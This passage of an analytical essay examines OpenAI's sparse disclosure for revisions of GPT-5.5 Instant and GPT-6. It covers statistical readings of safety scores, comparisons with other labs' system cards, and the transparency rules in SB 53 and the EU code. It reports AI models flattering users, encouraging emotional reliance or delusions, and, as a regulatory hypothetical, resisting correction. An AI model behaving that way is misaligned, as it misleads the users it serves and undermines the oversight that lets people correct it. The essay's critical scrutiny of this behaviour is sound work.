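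OpenAI calls the two models "comparable" in the last six categories, meaning only that the differences weren't statistically significant. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53. If so, GPT-5.5 Instant failed three prompts and GPT-5.3 Instant failed none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The new model would have had to fail six prompts, for a score of 88.7%, for the decline to be significant at the 5% level.

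With eight categories, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as a third, and OpenAI doesn't mention correcting for this. Still, the decline on gore is probably real, because a rerun that OpenAI published in August showed a larger gap.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant in long conversations with difficult simulated users. The model did worse on emotional reliance, which concerns replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI reported that this decline was not significant and that it saw no increase in such replies in live experiments with real users.

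In the August rerun, 1.3% of messages from GPT-5.3 Instant and 3.5% from GPT-5.5 Instant were unacceptable. Detecting a rise of that size 80% of the time would take about 750 messages from each version, and more if messages from the same conversation resemble one another, so the test may have been too small. The live result is also hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't give the rates or the number of users.

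OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. In August it made almost the same promise about its next models, without reporting what the first investigation found.

OpenAI doesn't say in the card what result would have stopped the release. It says the content tests ensure that the model "meets our safety bar", but doesn't define that bar. The explicit thresholds are for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the model crossed one of them, OpenAI added safeguards and still released it.

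OpenAI responded to the declines in a similar way. It relied on an extra filter for graphic sexual content, and on further restrictions on sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. GPT-5.5 Instant was also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but OpenAI called that result "directional rather than definitive". These may all be reasonable decisions, but a reader can't tell whether a 30-point drop on gore would have led to a different one.

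### Claims about manner

The card contains no measure of sycophancy, warmth or personality. The closest are the emotional-reliance test and a test of whether the model treats users with typically male and female names differently.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), describes the model's answers as "tighter and more to-the-point", with the same warmth, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and no gratuitous emojis. It gives figures for accuracy, such as 52.5% fewer invented claims on high-stakes questions, but illustrates the claimed changes in manner with sample answers.

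The card does include one relevant measurement, almost by accident. OpenAI adjusts its scores on health questions for length, because longer answers tend to score higher, and so it publishes the average length of the answers:

| Health test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,724 characters | 1,922 characters | +11% |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,693 | 1,794 | +6% |
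| HealthBench Consensus | 1,717 | 1,919 | +12% |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,285 | 2,775 | +21% |

Answers grew longer on all four tests. The tests used health questions, which may not be typical, and a longer answer can still be to the point. But 23 days after the launch, OpenAI revised the model, partly to make overly long answers less common.

### The revision of 28 May

OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. In the release note, the company described the model as now easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and better paced, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. The note contained no figures and didn't mention sycophancy. In a social media post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, an OpenAI research lead wrote that the previous version had been "too bullet pilled" and that the new one improved on sycophancy,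 factual accuracy and performance in different languages.

Safety scores for the revision appear in a card that OpenAI published on 6 August, ten weeks later and on the day it announced the model's replacement. That card also covers another revision, from June. The table shows the share of acceptable answers in some of the tests:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May revision | June revision | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
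|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Besides changing the model's style, the May revision reversed nearly all of the earlier decline in strictness about gore and made the model far stricter about sexual content than either predecessor. Neither change appears in the release note, so a novelist whose violent or erotic scenes were suddenly refused on 29 May would have found no explanation there.

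The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't fully keep the gains. OpenAI found it comparable to the June revision except on gore and sexual content, where it scored lower. These are the same two categories that had declined significantly in May. Perhaps the corrections were specific to the earlier model's training and had to be made again for Sol, but OpenAI doesn't explain the pattern in the card.

The August card's safety evaluations include no sycophancy test, so the only public evidence that the May revision flattered people less is one sentence in a post, which gives no number, test or definition. Emotional reliance did improve, but a model can stop encouraging dependence and still flatter users. Outsiders could have checked the claim if they had saved answers from before 28 May, since OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 Instant to API customers under the alias "chat-latest".

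Comparing cards can also mislead. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate in the May card and 100% in the August one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. A gradual decline across several releases would therefore be visible only if OpenAI kept rerunning older versions on the current tests. OpenAI did this for four older versions in the August card, which makes it more useful than the May card for tracking a model over time.

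### Better and worse cases

OpenAI had documented an earlier revision more fully. In October 2025 it retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress, also without changing the model's name, and 24 days later it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum reported that the update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. That delay is too long for someone deciding whether to rely on the new version, but the addendum shows that developers can publish a separate document for a revision that keeps the same name.

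On 29 October 2026, three weeks after GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's chat product, OpenAI updated it to give shorter answers and "reduce overly flattering language", according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update covered free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model they use after reaching their message limit. Two people using "GPT-6" on the same day could therefore get different amounts of flattery depending on what they paid.

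OpenAI doesn't say in that note how flattering GPT-6 had been or how much the update reduced the flattery. It described the 29 October update to users as a change in manner, but its *Deployment safety* site lists a safety document for it, an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card. Luna is the version of GPT-6 that free and Go users get.

Finding OpenAI's announcements means checking two logs, one for its models and one for ChatGPT as a product. The October update is in the model log, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) list only changes to usage allowances for that date. The June revision of GPT-5.5 Instant is missing from the model log but is in the ChatGPT log, where the August card directs readers.

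### OpenAI's promises and its record

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept its promise to announce updates fairly well, as far as outsiders can tell, though they would not normally know about an update it never announced. It has done less well at disclosing known limitations. The May 2026 note mentions that the model would lose a writing tool but lists no behavioral weaknesses, although OpenAI's card had described several in the previous version three weeks earlier.

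OpenAI had a working test for sycophancy by August 2025. Its card for GPT-5 presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the old model and 0.052 for the new one, where lower is better. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives no such score. OpenAI had probably still measured sycophancy, or at least looked for it, since the research lead said it had improved. But outsiders can no longer follow the score from one release to the next.

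The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that behavior can block a launch, although flattery and tone were not among the reasons. On 29 October 2026, the day of the flattery update, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. The company may have good reasons to let newer models use more judgment, but a tester who feels that a candidate's tone is slightly off now has less written guidance to cite.

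### Cards from Anthropic, Google and xAI

Other developers have published some of the measurements missing from the GPT-5.5 Instant card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 "a light read" and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a minor release by its number, compares the model's behavior with that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic had one model play a user in many invented scenarios and another score the conversations for traits that included sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions. This is much closer to a personality comparison than anything in OpenAI's card. However, the scores appear mostly in charts, and they don't show how often users would encounter these behaviors, because the scenarios were designed to provoke trouble.

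Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is much shorter, but it lists changes from the previous model in a single table, with rows for unjustified refusals and for tone. The tone row measures only whether the model refuses neutrally and doesn't preach, so a model could become far more flattering without changing that score.

xAI's card for Grok 4.1, a minor release of November 2025, contains a direct measure of sycophancy. The rate was more than twice the one in the company's card for Grok 4. xAI had promoted the new version partly for its personality and emotional intelligence, and released it anyway. Publishing a number evidently doesn't ensure that anybody acts on it, but it did let outsiders see the shift without running a test of their own.

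These three cards date from 2025, and companies often change their formats, so the cards are better evidence of what a developer can publish than of what each company publishes now.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model of that size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

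The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification qualifies. A company could base its criterion on added training, new capabilities or measured behavior, and only a criterion based on behavior would reliably cover a change of personality.

Even a revision that met the criterion might not lead to any disclosure about personality. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Flattery that harms people in separate conversations doesn't fit that definition. The revision of 28 May would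 probably not have required a report, and if it had, the report could have left out sycophancy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering dispositions. Companies that sign its safety chapter submit a report on each of their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. They must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the code's examples is a material change, for instance through further post-training, in the model's "propensities", which here means much the same as dispositions.

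The change must still bear on a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm. Signatories to the code must all assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An update that made a model more willing to resist correction would clearly count. Whether sycophancy counts is open to two plausible readings. The code describes manipulation as a strategic distortion of what people believe or do, and merely agreeing with everyone is not strategic. But a regulator could argue that reinforcing the delusions of a small share of several hundred million users is a public health risk even if it isn't strategic.

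Companies would send the updated report to the AI Office, but the code requires them to publish a summary only where necessary to reduce risk. A European regulator might therefore learn of a shift that users never hear about.

The EU's AI Act separately requires a public summary of the data used to train a model. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found a summary for that model but apparently none for the related models Sol and Terra. These summaries wouldn't reveal much about a minor release anyway, because they describe where the training data came from, and both the flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins came largely from reward signals.

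### Reasons for publishing less

OpenAI's main explanation is that changes in manner are hard to measure. When it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that tone, relevance and conversational flow are "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". In August 2024, it said of a GPT-4o update that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

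This reason is weaker now than it was in 2024. Findeis and colleagues tracked 40 traits for under $150. Their results were imprecise, and a company might reasonably hesitate to publish ratings that depend on how a judge model scores warmth. But OpenAI already publishes jailbreak results that it considers provisional, with a warning, and could do the same for tone.

Another reason not to publish a new card is that nothing important has changed. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing card for o3, because both use the same underlying model and o3-pro just thinks for longer. This avoids a second, nearly identical document. This justification is less convincing for dispositions, since in Kaplan's experiments the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning on and off.

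OpenAI added or revised text models in ChatGPT and its work products six times between 22 September and 29 October 2026. Writing a full card for each would be a lot of work, and few people would read them all. Most of the GPT-5.5 Instant card concerns dangerous capabilities, which a change of tone seldom affects. For the May revision, a table like the one above, with one more row for sycophancy, would have told users most of what they needed to know.

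Developers also have a reason to keep release notes vague that they don't usually give. A published sycophancy score could end up in a headline or in a lawsuit by someone a chatbot harmed, while a vague release note is unlikely to. xAI took that risk by publishing a score for Grok 4.1. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports its score may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.
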